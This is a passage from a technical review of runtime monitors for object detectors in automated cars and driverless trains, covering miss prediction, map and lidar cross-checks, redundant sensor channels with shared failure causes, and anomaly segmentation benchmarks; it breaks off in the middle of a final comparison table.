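A vehicle that receives an alarm has to slow down, stop or call a human operator. If it does so whenever the monitor rejects a frame, it may spend much of a busy route braking. At ten frames per second, even the 5% false-alarm rate on safe images would mean one false alarm every two seconds if frames were independent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the false alarms would come in bursts, and waiting for several alarms in a row would not remove them all.

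Even in accepted images, the detector missed 15.5% of the people. It is unclear how many of these misses matter for driving, because COCO consists of ordinary photographs and the label does not distinguish a half-hidden face at the back of a crowd from a person standing in front of the camera. KGFP also has to run DINO alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the added computation as significant and leave measuring the delay to future work.

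### Driving scenes and lidar

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) tested a monitor on driving scenes that needs less computation because it doesn't use a second image network. Earlier monitors of this type mostly read the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. LFA combines features from four layers and learns how much weight to give each.

LFA reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91 with two detector designs on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of road images. Its AUROC was always slightly better than that of monitors that read one layer, but it did not always overlook fewer misses. With one detector on KITTI, LFA gave no alarm on 21% of the frames that contained a miss, compared with 6% for a monitor that read only the last layer.

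Misses are harder to predict with lidar. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, which detects objects in lidar point clouds. Its premise is that misses often develop over several frames, as an object becomes hidden or returns fewer laser points, and that a monitor might recognise this development.

TRIM reduces each channel of selected CenterPoint layers to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best choice of layers gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers for the current frame and the previous three, a span of 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint is currently missing an object. A miss counts only if the object is a road user up to 50 metres ahead and at most 5.5 metres to either side, which excludes many objects that don't matter to the vehicle.

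Yatbaz and colleagues compared TRIM, which reads a sequence of frames, with an otherwise identical monitor that reads a single frame. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, using the sequence raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a setting that catches 95% of the frames with a miss, it lowered the share of good frames that triggered a false alarm from 81.8% to 75.9%. The improvement is small. Repeated training runs gave similar values, but they all used the same 150 test scenes, so the result could differ on other scenes.

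The test set has 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so the published rates convert into numbers of alarms:

| Share of frames with a miss that TRIM catches | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

At the 95% setting, TRIM raises an alarm on nearly four frames in five. That is close to raising one on every frame, which would be right 15% of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation within a larger safety system, not as an alarm on its own.

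They also tested the detector's own confidence as a warning sign, and it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. Their explanation is that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest confidence score in the frame. For example, the detector can give five cars high scores and still miss a pedestrian between them.

### Why unfamiliar images are a different problem

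Many runtime monitors check for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. One common method records the range of each neuron's activation during training and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists 16 monitors. Ten of them target some form of unfamiliar input, and only one, an earlier lidar monitor by Yatbaz's group, targets missed objects.

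An OOD monitor can work perfectly and still not flag the objects a detector misses. YOLOv8 failed to find 35.7% of the people in COCO's test images, which are of the same kind as its training images. Schotschneider and colleagues call such failures generalisation errors and distinguish them from OOD errors. An image of a small, half-hidden person on an ordinary street is not out of distribution, so an OOD monitor should not raise an alarm, even if the detector misses the person.

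Conversely, the detector may handle an unfamiliar image well. In COCO-O's pictures of rain, snow and fog, YOLOv8 found 66.1% of the people, slightly more than in COCO. The two datasets differ in the number and size of the people shown, so this does not mean that fog improves detection. But a monitor that rejected every foggy picture would have stopped the vehicle in conditions where this detector did no worse than usual.

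Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well three OOD methods separate safe from unsafe images. On COCO their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.54, almost the same as guessing, while KGFP reached 0.93. On COCO-O two of the three improved to between 0.66 and 0.69, because a drawing or a tattoo is both unfamiliar and hard for the detector. Unlike the OOD methods, KGFP had the advantage of training on labelled misses, and the comparison shows that unfamiliarity alone was a poor substitute for those labels.

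OOD detection remains useful for telling whether a vehicle has left its ODD. It may also react to an unknown object, but a single mattress on an otherwise normal track changes only a small part of the image. Pixel-level anomaly detection suits that case better.

### When a miss becomes a hazard

All the monitors above predict misses in single frames, but one miss usually doesn't cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives the example of a car stopped ahead. Once the car has been detected, the tracking software loses it only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash.

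At the 40 km/h and ten frames per second assumed elsewhere in the study, the fourteen frames last 1.4 seconds, and the vehicle travels about 16 metres. An alarm has to arrive within that time and leave enough distance to brake. If the vehicle waits for three alarms in a row to avoid needless stops, it uses up 0.3 seconds of that time.

Salvi and colleagues use a miss rate of about 0.23 per frame in their safety argument. If frames were independent, fourteen misses in a row would occur about once in 770 million sequences. Because misses tend to persist, the real rate is probably far higher and could approach 0.23. Salvi and colleagues cautiously assume that every missed stopped car leads to a crash.

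Their own monitor does not read activations. It learns readable rules about the conditions in which the detector fails, based on weather, type of road, time of day and image qualities such as contrast. They tested it against other classifiers on single images from BDD100K:

| Monitor | Images with a hazardous miss caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 43.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 76.9% |
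| Rule-based (Salvi and colleagues) | 0% | 3.2% |

Hazardous misses occurred in only about ten of the roughly 2,300 test images, so the first column is based on very few cases. Salvi and colleagues' monitor caught none of these misses. They count it as a strength that the monitor hardly disturbs the drive, but one that never raised an alarm would have caught just as many without disturbing the drive at all. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised a needless alarm on three images in four. The rules may be more useful before operation, when developers decide which conditions to exclude from the ODD.

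### Locations, labels and shared blind spots

An alarm for a whole frame does not locate the missed object, so the planning software cannot steer around the object or determine whether it is on the track or behind a fence. The software can only treat the entire scene as dangerous. TRIM reduces this problem by checking only the area ahead, and the sign and body-part monitors avoid it. Zimmermann and colleagues name localisation as a possible extension of KGFP.

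The monitor is also limited by its labels. An unlabelled mattress counts as background here too, so a frame in which the detector misses it trains the monitor not to raise an alarm. When Keser and Knoll examined false alarms, they found objects missing from KITTI's labels, including distant vehicles. They suggest that their monitor may have detected these gaps. In the examples they show, however, the detector had found the unlabelled objects, so complete labels would not turn those alarms into correctly predicted misses.

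Labelled misses are also specific to one detector. A new version has different activations and misses different objects, so developers have to label its misses and retrain the monitor. They should use images that the detector was not trained on, because its misses on those are more typical of real use. Keser and Knoll set such images aside, but Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP on COCO's training images, which YOLOv8 had already been trained on.

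A monitor that reads the detector's activations can find a missed object only if the object affected those activations. Adding DINO widens the range of objects the monitor can find, because DINO learned from other images and for another purpose, but it receives the same camera image. If a person in dark clothes on an unlit track is indistinguishable from the background in that image, neither network's activations can help the monitor find them.

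## Second sensors and maps that show something was missed

A map, a lidar or a second camera may supply information that the detector's image lacks. If the map shows a signal 40 metres ahead and the detector detects none, one of them must be wrong, and the vehicle can slow down without first determining which.

### Known signal positions in the shunting yard

In the shunting yard simulated by Gruteser and colleagues in Düsseldorf, the shield uses a map of this kind. The steering system computes how far the train may go from the objects the detector reports. A signal comes into view when the train is less than 10 distance units away. If the map shows a signal within that range but the detector reports none, the shield disables every operation that moves the train, so the train stops in front of the signal.

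Without the shield, the steering system has no protection against a miss. Leuschel and colleagues verified that the train never reaches a dangerous situation if it moves forward only after correctly detecting all signals, points and obstacles and the course of the track. The proof therefore doesn't apply after a miss. It also covers only reduced versions of the model, such as one with known signal positions. The full model has too many possible states to check exhaustively, so the group turned to simulation.

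With the shield on and the certificate checker off, about 17% of the simulated runs still ended in danger. A map can record where a signal stands but not what it currently shows. If the detector reads a stop signal as "track free", the shield doesn't intervene, because the detector has reported a signal in the right place. The shield also doesn't catch the error if the detector reports a signal and then misses its change to stop.

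Gruteser and colleagues conclude that known positions are not enough and plan to improve the shield. One possible fix would require a fresh detection at every step until the train has passed the signal, but the train would then also brake whenever the detector missed the signal in a single frame.

A train doesn't need a camera to read signals if the railway sends it their state electronically, as the European Train Control System does. Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022) say in *Standardisation Consideration for Autonomous Train Control* that on such lines, a driverless freight train needs AI only to detect obstacles.

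### Moved signs and outdated maps

The shield also ignores any signal that the detector reports away from the mapped positions. This rule and the stopping rule can both go wrong when the map no longer matches the yard:

| Situation | Detector | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Signal stands where the map places it | Misses it | Stops before the signal |
| Signal removed, map unchanged | Correctly reports nothing | Stops at an empty spot |
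| Signal moved closer to the train, map unchanged | Misses it | Passes the signal, then stops at the old position |
| Temporary stop sign, not on the map | Misses it | Drives past |
| Temporary stop sign, not on the map | Correctly reports it | Ignores the report and drives past |

The last case is the most worrying, because the shield discards a correct detection of a stop sign. A safer rule would ignore unexpected permission to drive but obey an unexpected stop sign. This rule would need a detector that gives far fewer false stop signals than the group's detector, or the train would again halt almost immediately. Without this rule, staff have to enter every temporary sign on the map before a train arrives.

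Keeping a map current takes continuous work. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska note in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* that railways do not always know the exact position of their own track, because they never needed to. Several projects are now building detailed 3D models, but these become outdated as plants grow, builders put up noise barriers and weather changes the shape of the ground. A ban on effective herbicides can also change how the trackside looks.

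The system must also locate the train on the map. If the position error is larger than the shield's tolerance, the train stops for a signal it cannot detect and does not respond to the real one a little further along. In the design by Haxthausen and colleagues, a train with an uncertain position slows down until it has reliable position data again, for example from a balise, a transponder on the track at a precisely known location.

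Landmarks on the map could also be used to test the detector continuously. If it misses a mast that should be visible 100 metres ahead, fog or a dirty lens may be hiding people at that distance too, and the train could slow down as a precaution. Finding the masts would be much weaker evidence that the detector would also find people, since it can find every mast and still miss a crouching person. Maps don't list people, fallen trees or mattresses, so checking for missed obstacles requires a different method.

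### Proof that the path is clear

One option is to require evidence that the path is empty and to brake whenever that evidence is missing. Jackson's group designed a lidar certificate for this purpose as part of its work on certified control. Leuschel and colleagues describe the task as much narrower than their own, because the system only has to establish whether there is a large object ahead that requires full braking, without classifying anything.

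The logic of a clear-path certificate is as follows:

1. The lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how far each one travels. A pulse that returns from the track bed 60 metres ahead must have crossed the space in between without hitting anything.
2. The controller selects pulses that travelled at least as far as the vehicle needs to stop, and puts these signed measurements into the certificate.
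3. The monitor checks that the selected pulses cover the whole width of the path and that no gap between them could hide an obstacle of the size that matters.
4. If a gap is too large, the check fails and the vehicle brakes.

In snow, for example, some pulses hit snowflakes, and the controller has to leave those out of the proof. If it mistakes a person for snow and leaves out every pulse that hit them, the remaining pulses have a gap the size of a person, and the check fails. Leaving out measurements can only weaken the proof, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the controller to identify snow correctly. An object of unknown type leaves a gap in the same way, because the check doesn't use object types.

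Perception Simplex, an architecture for cars by Bansal and colleagues, detects obstacles directly with a conventional lidar algorithm, which groups points into obstacles without naming their type. If the car could hit one of these obstacles and its neural detector has not reported it, the car takes corrective action. Engineers can analyse the limits of such an algorithm, which they cannot yet do for a neural network.

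The spacing of the lidar pulses physically limits both methods. The table assumes 0.1 degrees between neighbouring pulses, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² and no reaction time.

| Speed | Braking distance | Gap between pulses at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 34 m | 6 cm |
| 60 km/h | 198 m | 35 cm |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 1.4 m |

At 25 km/h, the highest speed in the French railway trials that Haxthausen and colleagues mention, this lidar could rule out the presence of any object much larger than a brick. At 120 km/h, a person could stand between two pulses and be missed by both, so the certificate would have to fail every time, even if the lidar had enough range.

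Pulses can reach the track bed even when a branch is hanging at windscreen height, so the certificate has to cover the whole space that the train will pass through. Low objects are also difficult, because the monitor has to ignore anything below some minimum size.

Dark objects reflect little light and may return no pulse. An algorithm that looks for obstacles can miss them, but a clear-path check needs returned pulses to confirm that the path is clear, so it fails and the vehicle brakes. The check also raises false alarms when the track itself returns no pulse, for instance because it is wet. Tall grass or a plastic bag can block enough pulses to stop a train, because the check cannot distinguish harmless objects from dangerous ones.

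### Comparing two lists of objects

A vehicle with two perception systems can compare their outputs. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that does this for a camera and a lidar, each with its own AI that produces a list of objects. The monitor computes a region around the car from its size, speed, steering angle and braking ability, and compares the two lists only inside that region. It therefore ignores differences over, for example, a distant parked car. If the lists differ by more than set limits, the monitor marks the perception as invalid and the vehicle changes to a safer mode. The evaluation was qualitative and used a model car in a laboratory.

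Two sensors cost more than one, so in *FuzzRisk*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to get a second list of objects from the same camera. A neural network estimates how far away each pixel is. Their program then emphasises nearby surfaces, subtracts an average image to remove the road and draws boxes around the remaining edges. Since these boxes have no class, they can in principle contain objects of any type.

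The program pairs the boxes with the detector's own and measures how well each pair agrees in position and distance. A box without a partner, which may be an object that the detector missed, gets the worst possible score. Fuzzy-logic rules then convert the average scores into a collision risk for the frame.

Both methods found fewer than half of the labelled objects in nuScenes driving scenes:

| Conditions | Found from the distance estimate | Found by the detector |
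|---|---|---|
| Normal, strict matching | 23% | 41% |
| Normal, looser matching | 37% | 48% |
| Added image noise, looser matching | 24% | 21% |
| Added snow, looser matching | 28% | 23% |

In normal conditions the second list is clearly worse than the first, but it could still help if it contains different objects. With looser matching, the two lists together could cover from 48% of the objects, if everything in the shorter list is also in the longer one, to 85%, if they have nothing in common. If the two methods' misses were independent, the lists would cover 67%. The rows for noise and snow suggest a problem, because the same damaged image made both methods worse.

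Liao and colleagues also measured how well their agreement scores correlate with the detector's scores against hand-made labels. With looser matching, the correlations were 0.65 for position and 0.72 for distance, so disagreement between the lists is informative but a poor substitute for labels.

Sensors outside a vehicle can detect objects that its own sensors cannot, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* that cars and roadside sensors exchange lists of objects by radio. A monitor would merge the lists into one model of the scene, add the positions of people who share their location by phone, and compare each car's list with that model.

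This is a concept they plan to test in simulation. They discuss where the monitor should run. A monitor on a roadside computer would be independent of the car but might respond too slowly, while one on board would have to process many messages. Railways could start with fixed danger points such as level crossings, where Peleska and colleagues suggest lights and cameras.

None of these comparisons can reveal an object that is missing from every list, because there is no disagreement to detect. The more often both channels miss the same object, the less a second channel reduces the risk.

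### A risk model for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated the risk that the system reports "no obstacle" when there is one, for freight trains with no staff on board and a top speed of 120 km/h. They chose this top speed because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection on faster trains. They allow the error at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). This is less strict than the limit of once in 100 million hours for the most demanding functions, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

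Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor, wiring and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If both report one but at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance. Prolonged disagreement counts as a fault.

Reports on existing systems suggest that neither type of channel currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues assume 4% in their main example. If the misses are independent, the module misses

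0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016,

or 16 obstacles in 10,000. They confirmed with a detailed probabilistic model of the module that sensor and voter faults add almost nothing to this figure.

They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or receives degraded sensor data twice in 24 hours. A single module would then fail dangerously 2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, more than a thousand times the limit. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from these inputs, but the error does not affect the final result.

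The full design therefore combines three modules, with different training and different software, and brakes unless all three report a clear track. The dangerous event then requires all six channels to fail together:

hazard rate = 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That is almost 300 times better than the limit, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already be certified, even with cameras alone. Existing European railway standards would not be sufficient, because under EN 50129, redundancy counts only as a defence against random hardware faults. They propose ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which also allows for errors that remain after machine learning.

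### When several channels miss the same object

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the channels fail independently. Take two channels that each miss 1 object in 100. With independent misses, both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog or an object that blends into the background:

joint miss rate = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 925.

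The second channel now reduces misses by a factor of about 9 instead of 100. A third channel that shares the same cause would lower the miss rate only to about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million for three independent channels.

The freight-train design is much more sensitive to this effect because it relies on six channels. At two encounters a day, to stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, all six channels can miss the same obstacle in only about 1.2 of every million encounters. Each channel alone misses 40,000 in a million. The design therefore exceeds its limit if more than one in 33,000 of a channel's misses has a cause that affects all six. If a tenth of the misses had such a cause, the hazard rate would be about 3,300 times the limit.

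Channels can miss the same obstacles without sharing a fault. Suppose that nine obstacles in ten appear in good light, where each channel misses 1%, and one in ten appears in poor light, where each misses 31%. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the channels are independent within each condition, two of them jointly miss 0.97% of all obstacles instead of 0.16%, because their misses concentrate in poor light. All six jointly miss about 89 in a million, which puts the hazard rate at 74 times the limit. These percentages are invented, but detectors do perform worse in bad conditions, and a calculation based on average miss rates leaves this out.

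### How to test for independence

Separate cameras, processors and power supplies are good evidence that a hardware fault will not disable two channels at once. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that bad weather can affect both cameras, but they expect at least one channel to recognise it. Fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and snow or sand looks like white noise. Either pattern would trigger an emergency stop.

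Less extreme conditions may not trigger such an alarm. Haxthausen and colleagues mention low sun in line with the rails, which can saturate a sensor, and a spot on the lens that hides an obstacle. The sun would affect every camera that points forward. Combining different types of sensor reduces this risk, and both groups recommend adding radar or lidar.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the image-processing software. Both channels process the same test images, and an explanation method marks the pixels essential to each result. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are not, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

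This test probably does not measure whether the channels' errors are independent. When both channels correctly detect an obstacle, the essential pixels for each should mostly be those that show the obstacle, so the two sets would be related even if the errors were independent. Conversely, two channels can rely on different features of a person, such as outline and colour, and still both fail when the person is in shadow. The paper proposes the test but does not report a trial of it.

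A more direct method is to count how often both channels miss the same labelled obstacle. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both should miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles. If a tenth of the misses share a cause, the expected number rises to about 53, so a test of this size could distinguish the two cases. As with any miss rate, developers should count separately for each type of obstacle and each condition.

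Counting is much harder for six channels, because the developers would need millions of realistic encounters to show that the channels jointly miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million. Without that many, they have to assume that what holds for pairs of channels also holds for all six. The safe.trAIn experiments with two ordinary person detectors gave some evidence that similar networks do not fail independently.

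### How safe the system has to be

The safety target determines whether shared causes rule out a design, and railway experts do not agree on what it should be. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that published analyses reach partly different results. The safe.trAIn project considers it acceptable for the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed.

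A single two-channel module could meet that target. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.16% if the channels are independent, 0.53% if a tenth of the misses share a cause, and 0.97% in the example with good and poor light. But at two encounters a day, a 1% failure rate means about 8 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, more than 8,000 times the limit in the freight-train model. The gap is smaller if encounters are much rarer.

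Comparison with human drivers also leaves the target uncertain. A simple estimate of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target for the machine. But Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study that found drivers could prevent only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they often see the obstacle too late to stop. A system that only had to match this record could miss far more than one obstacle in 100.

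### What the extra braking costs

A voter that brakes as soon as one channel reports an obstacle also brakes for every channel's false alarms. Suppose that three independent channels each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of checks on an empty track. The result then depends on how many channels must report an obstacle before the train brakes:

| Channels needed to trigger braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms per check of an empty track |
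|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 34 |
| Two | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Three | 1 in 34 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The freight-train design brakes when any one of its six channels reports an obstacle. If each channel raised one false alarm in 100 hours, the train would stop needlessly about every 17 hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 12 hours a day, would make 72 such stops daily. The published risk calculation leaves out these needless stops because it covers only situations in which there is an obstacle or the sensor data are degraded.

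Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms as an availability problem and misses as a safety problem. But false alarms can affect safety too, and Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals. For an unstaffed freight train, the main effects of a false alarm are delay, a blocked line and the time someone spends investigating.

A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a programme to digitalise the German railway, assigns a predefined reaction to each zone around the track. In one of its simulations, the train first used its headlights, horn and normal service brake, and switched to the emergency brake only when the remaining distance became too short. If one channel gives a warning that the others do not confirm, such a train could sound its horn, slow down and collect more images before deciding whether to stop.

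This only works if the first channel detects the obstacle early enough. A train travelling at 120 km/h needs 794 metres for an emergency stop. If its cameras first detect the obstacle at 800 metres, it has only 6 metres to spare for a second look.

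## Learned detection of obstacles outside the trained classes

A detector can miss a mattress on the track, even when it is plainly visible in the camera image, because the detector has no class for it. On roads, debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

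To find obstacles outside the trained classes, anomaly segmentation scores each pixel by how poorly it fits every class the network was trained on. Unlike an out-of-distribution alarm for the whole image, these scores show where the obstacle is.

### Why an unknown object disappears

Most research on anomaly segmentation starts from a network that assigns a class to every pixel, rather than from an object detector, which treats an unlabelled mattress as background. The network is usually trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes such as road, car, person and vegetation.

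This network, too, must assign the mattress a class, and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that "none of the known categories" is not among its options. The network therefore labels the mattress as road, car or whichever other known class fits best. It often assigns this label high confidence, because its training did not penalise confidence about objects it had never processed.

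### Scoring a pixel

For each pixel, the network computes one raw value z per class. The softmax function turns these values into shares that add up to 1, and a simple anomaly score is what remains after subtracting the largest share:

share of class k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j),

anomaly score = 1 − largest share.

The table applies this to an invented network with three classes.

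| Pixel | Raw values (road, car, vegetation) | Largest share | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean asphalt | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% road | 0.003 |
| Mattress, network undecided | 2, 1.5, 1 | 51% road | 0.49 |
| Mattress, network confident | 3, −1, −2 | 98% road | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.3 would catch the undecided case but miss the confident one. Nekrasov and colleagues tested standard methods on lidar data and found that networks tended to make confident errors.

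In the last row, the evidence for road is weak (3, compared with 8 for real asphalt), but the softmax shares don't show this because the evidence for the other classes is even weaker. A variant of the score keeps this information by using the largest raw value. On one set of road images, it raised average precision, a measure explained below, from 6% to 19%. Other methods take objects from unrelated photographs, paste them into street scenes and retrain the network on the results, so that it learns to give low shares to things outside its classes.

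### Limiting the search to the road or track

Many unfamiliar objects in an image, such as an unusual sculpture in a front garden, are harmless. A program can discard them by keeping only unfamiliar objects on the road or, for a train, in the space the train will pass through.

The region also helps with familiar objects in the wrong place. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, give the example of a fallen tree. A network that recognises the tree as the known class "vegetation" gives it a low anomaly score even if it is lying across the road. Chan and colleagues therefore separate anomaly segmentation, which targets any object of an unknown class, from obstacle segmentation, which targets anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, whether or not its class is known. Obstacle segmentation is closer to what a vehicle needs, and it avoids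 arguments about whether, for example, a rickshaw counts as a car.

A program usually has to estimate the region from the same image, which creates new ways to miss an obstacle. If the network mistakes the mattress for part of the road, the region contains no anomaly. If it draws the edge of the road around the mattress, the mattress lies outside the region.

### The benchmarks

The Lost and Found dataset, published in 2016, shows small obstacles on German streets. Its test set has 1,203 images but only nine types of object, because many images are frames from the same videos. It also counts children and bicycles as unknown, although both are in the Cityscapes training data. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children and bicycles and some wrongly labelled ones, which left 1,043 images and seven types of object.

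Fishyscapes uses part of Lost and Found and adds a set called Static, made by pasting objects into Cityscapes images. Pasting gives more variety but less realism.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has one dataset for each of its two tasks. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web with 26 types of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The labels are secret, so developers must submit their results to a server and cannot tune a method to the answers. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues left them out of their experiments because they differ so much from the rest.

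Spotting the Unexpected (STU) uses lidar as well as cameras. It has 70 sequences with unknown objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, and a label for every lidar point. Its 128-beam lidar recorded objects up to 150 metres away, but the evaluation covers only objects within 50 metres that returned more than five points, partly because the training data have no labels beyond 50 metres. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at 30 km/h or less.

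### Pixel scores and whole obstacles

Researchers mostly report two pixel-level measures. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it is high if obstacle pixels have higher anomaly scores than other pixels. FPR95 is the percentage of other pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles when the threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles cover 0.12% of the average image and clear road covers 39%. One of the methods described below has an FPR95 of 3.8% on this benchmark. At that threshold it marks

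0.95 × 0.12% = 0.11% of the image correctly, and

0.038 × 39% = 1.5% of the image wrongly,

or about 13 false pixels for every right one.

Pixel measures also favour large, close objects. Suppose a test set contains one nearby obstacle of 9,000 pixels and nine distant ones of 100 pixels each. A method that finds only the nearby one detects 91% of the obstacle pixels but misses nine of the ten obstacles.

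SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole obstacles. It counts an obstacle as found if the predicted regions overlap it enough. It uses these matches to compute an F-score, here called F1, averaged over overlap thresholds from 25% to 75%.

The difference is large on STU. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are combined. The ensemble had a high AUROC for lidar points, 0.91, but its average precision was 6.9% and it found only 17.7% of the objects. Its reported recognition quality was 9.1%. By the usual formula, these last two figures imply about 15 false objects for every correct one.

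None of these measures gives the distance at which a method first finds an obstacle. A method that finds a tree stump in the last ten frames before impact may score better than one that finds it in only three frames while it is still far away, although only the second leaves time to stop.

### Road gaps checked with CLIP

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, look for holes in the road surface. Their method needs no retraining and adds the following steps to an existing segmentation network:

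1. The network produces 100 candidate masks, one of which regularly covers the road.
2. A program traces the outline of this mask and fills it in. Any gap inside the outline that the network did not mark as road may be an obstacle.
3. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
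4. If CLIP is more than 80% confident that the gap shows a known class, the program discards it. Otherwise, it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

The program then merges these gaps with a general anomaly map from an earlier method, Maskomaly. On the Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes, average precision rose from 17% with Maskomaly alone to 67%, and FPR95 fell from 36% to 11%.

The CLIP step is risky if the main detector is unreliable. It discards a gap containing a person because "person" is a known class, which makes sense only if the detector has already reported that person. If the detector missed them, the step discards the evidence of the miss. It would be better for a safety monitor to keep every gap and compare it with the detector's list.

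### Road confidence checked with depth

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) also starts from the road. It uses SAM 2, a general-purpose network that outlines whatever a user points to. The program marks three points low in the image as road and two points higher up as not road, and draws a box around the lower 70% of the image. SAM 2 then gives each pixel a raw value for being road. As in the earlier example, the anomaly score is one minus the share corresponding to that value, and pixels scoring above 0.5 form candidate obstacles.

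Shadows, lane markings and manhole covers often exceed this threshold. To help remove them, the program uses a second network to estimate the relative depth of every pixel, then compares each candidate's median depth with that of the ring of road around it. A manhole cover has nearly the same depth as the surrounding road, but a box does not. The program discards a candidate if the two medians differ by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also discards candidates smaller than 200 pixels. Candidates of 500 pixels or more that touch the bottom edge of the image are usually the car's own bonnet, so the program discards those too.

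These filters show that a pixel-level metric can be a poor measure of how well a method detects whole obstacles. On Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), a set of 20 videos, pixel-level average precision was 93% before and after filtering, because the filters do not change the pixel scores. The F1 score for whole obstacles, however, rose from 3% to 34%. Most of the gain came from removing small fragments. The depth check added about 11 points on SOS but less than one on Lost and Found.

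The filters can also discard real obstacles. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that the depth check may remove flat debris, which they consider less dangerous. They justify the bonnet rule by noting that real obstacles rarely span the whole image, but the rule tests only size and contact with the bottom edge. An object directly in front of a stationary vehicle could meet both conditions. It could also cover one of the points that the program marks as road, and SAM 2 might then segment the object as the road.

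### Using several frames

Methods that process single images can mark an obstacle in one frame and miss it in the next. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 existing methods on video and introduces two new ones. The better of the two, CC-SAM2, adds the known road classes to SAM 2 and processes two frames at a time.

On Lost and Found, CC-SAM2 had the lowest FPR95 of all methods tested and the most consistent results from frame to frame. However, its F1 score for whole obstacles was only 15%, compared with 47% for the best single-image method. Average precision on SOS fell from 65% to 17% with eight frames instead of two. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames, about three per second, were too far apart.

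They also built AsRO, a test set of 12 long videos from China. CC-SAM2 did better on it than the single-image methods, but its F1 score was still only 0.5%. All methods raised many false alarms in night scenes and on Indian roads, which look unlike the German training images.

The table compares the three approaches. All values are percentages, and lower is better for FPR95.

| Method | Test images | Average precision | FPR95 | F1, whole obstacles |
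|---|---|---|---|---|
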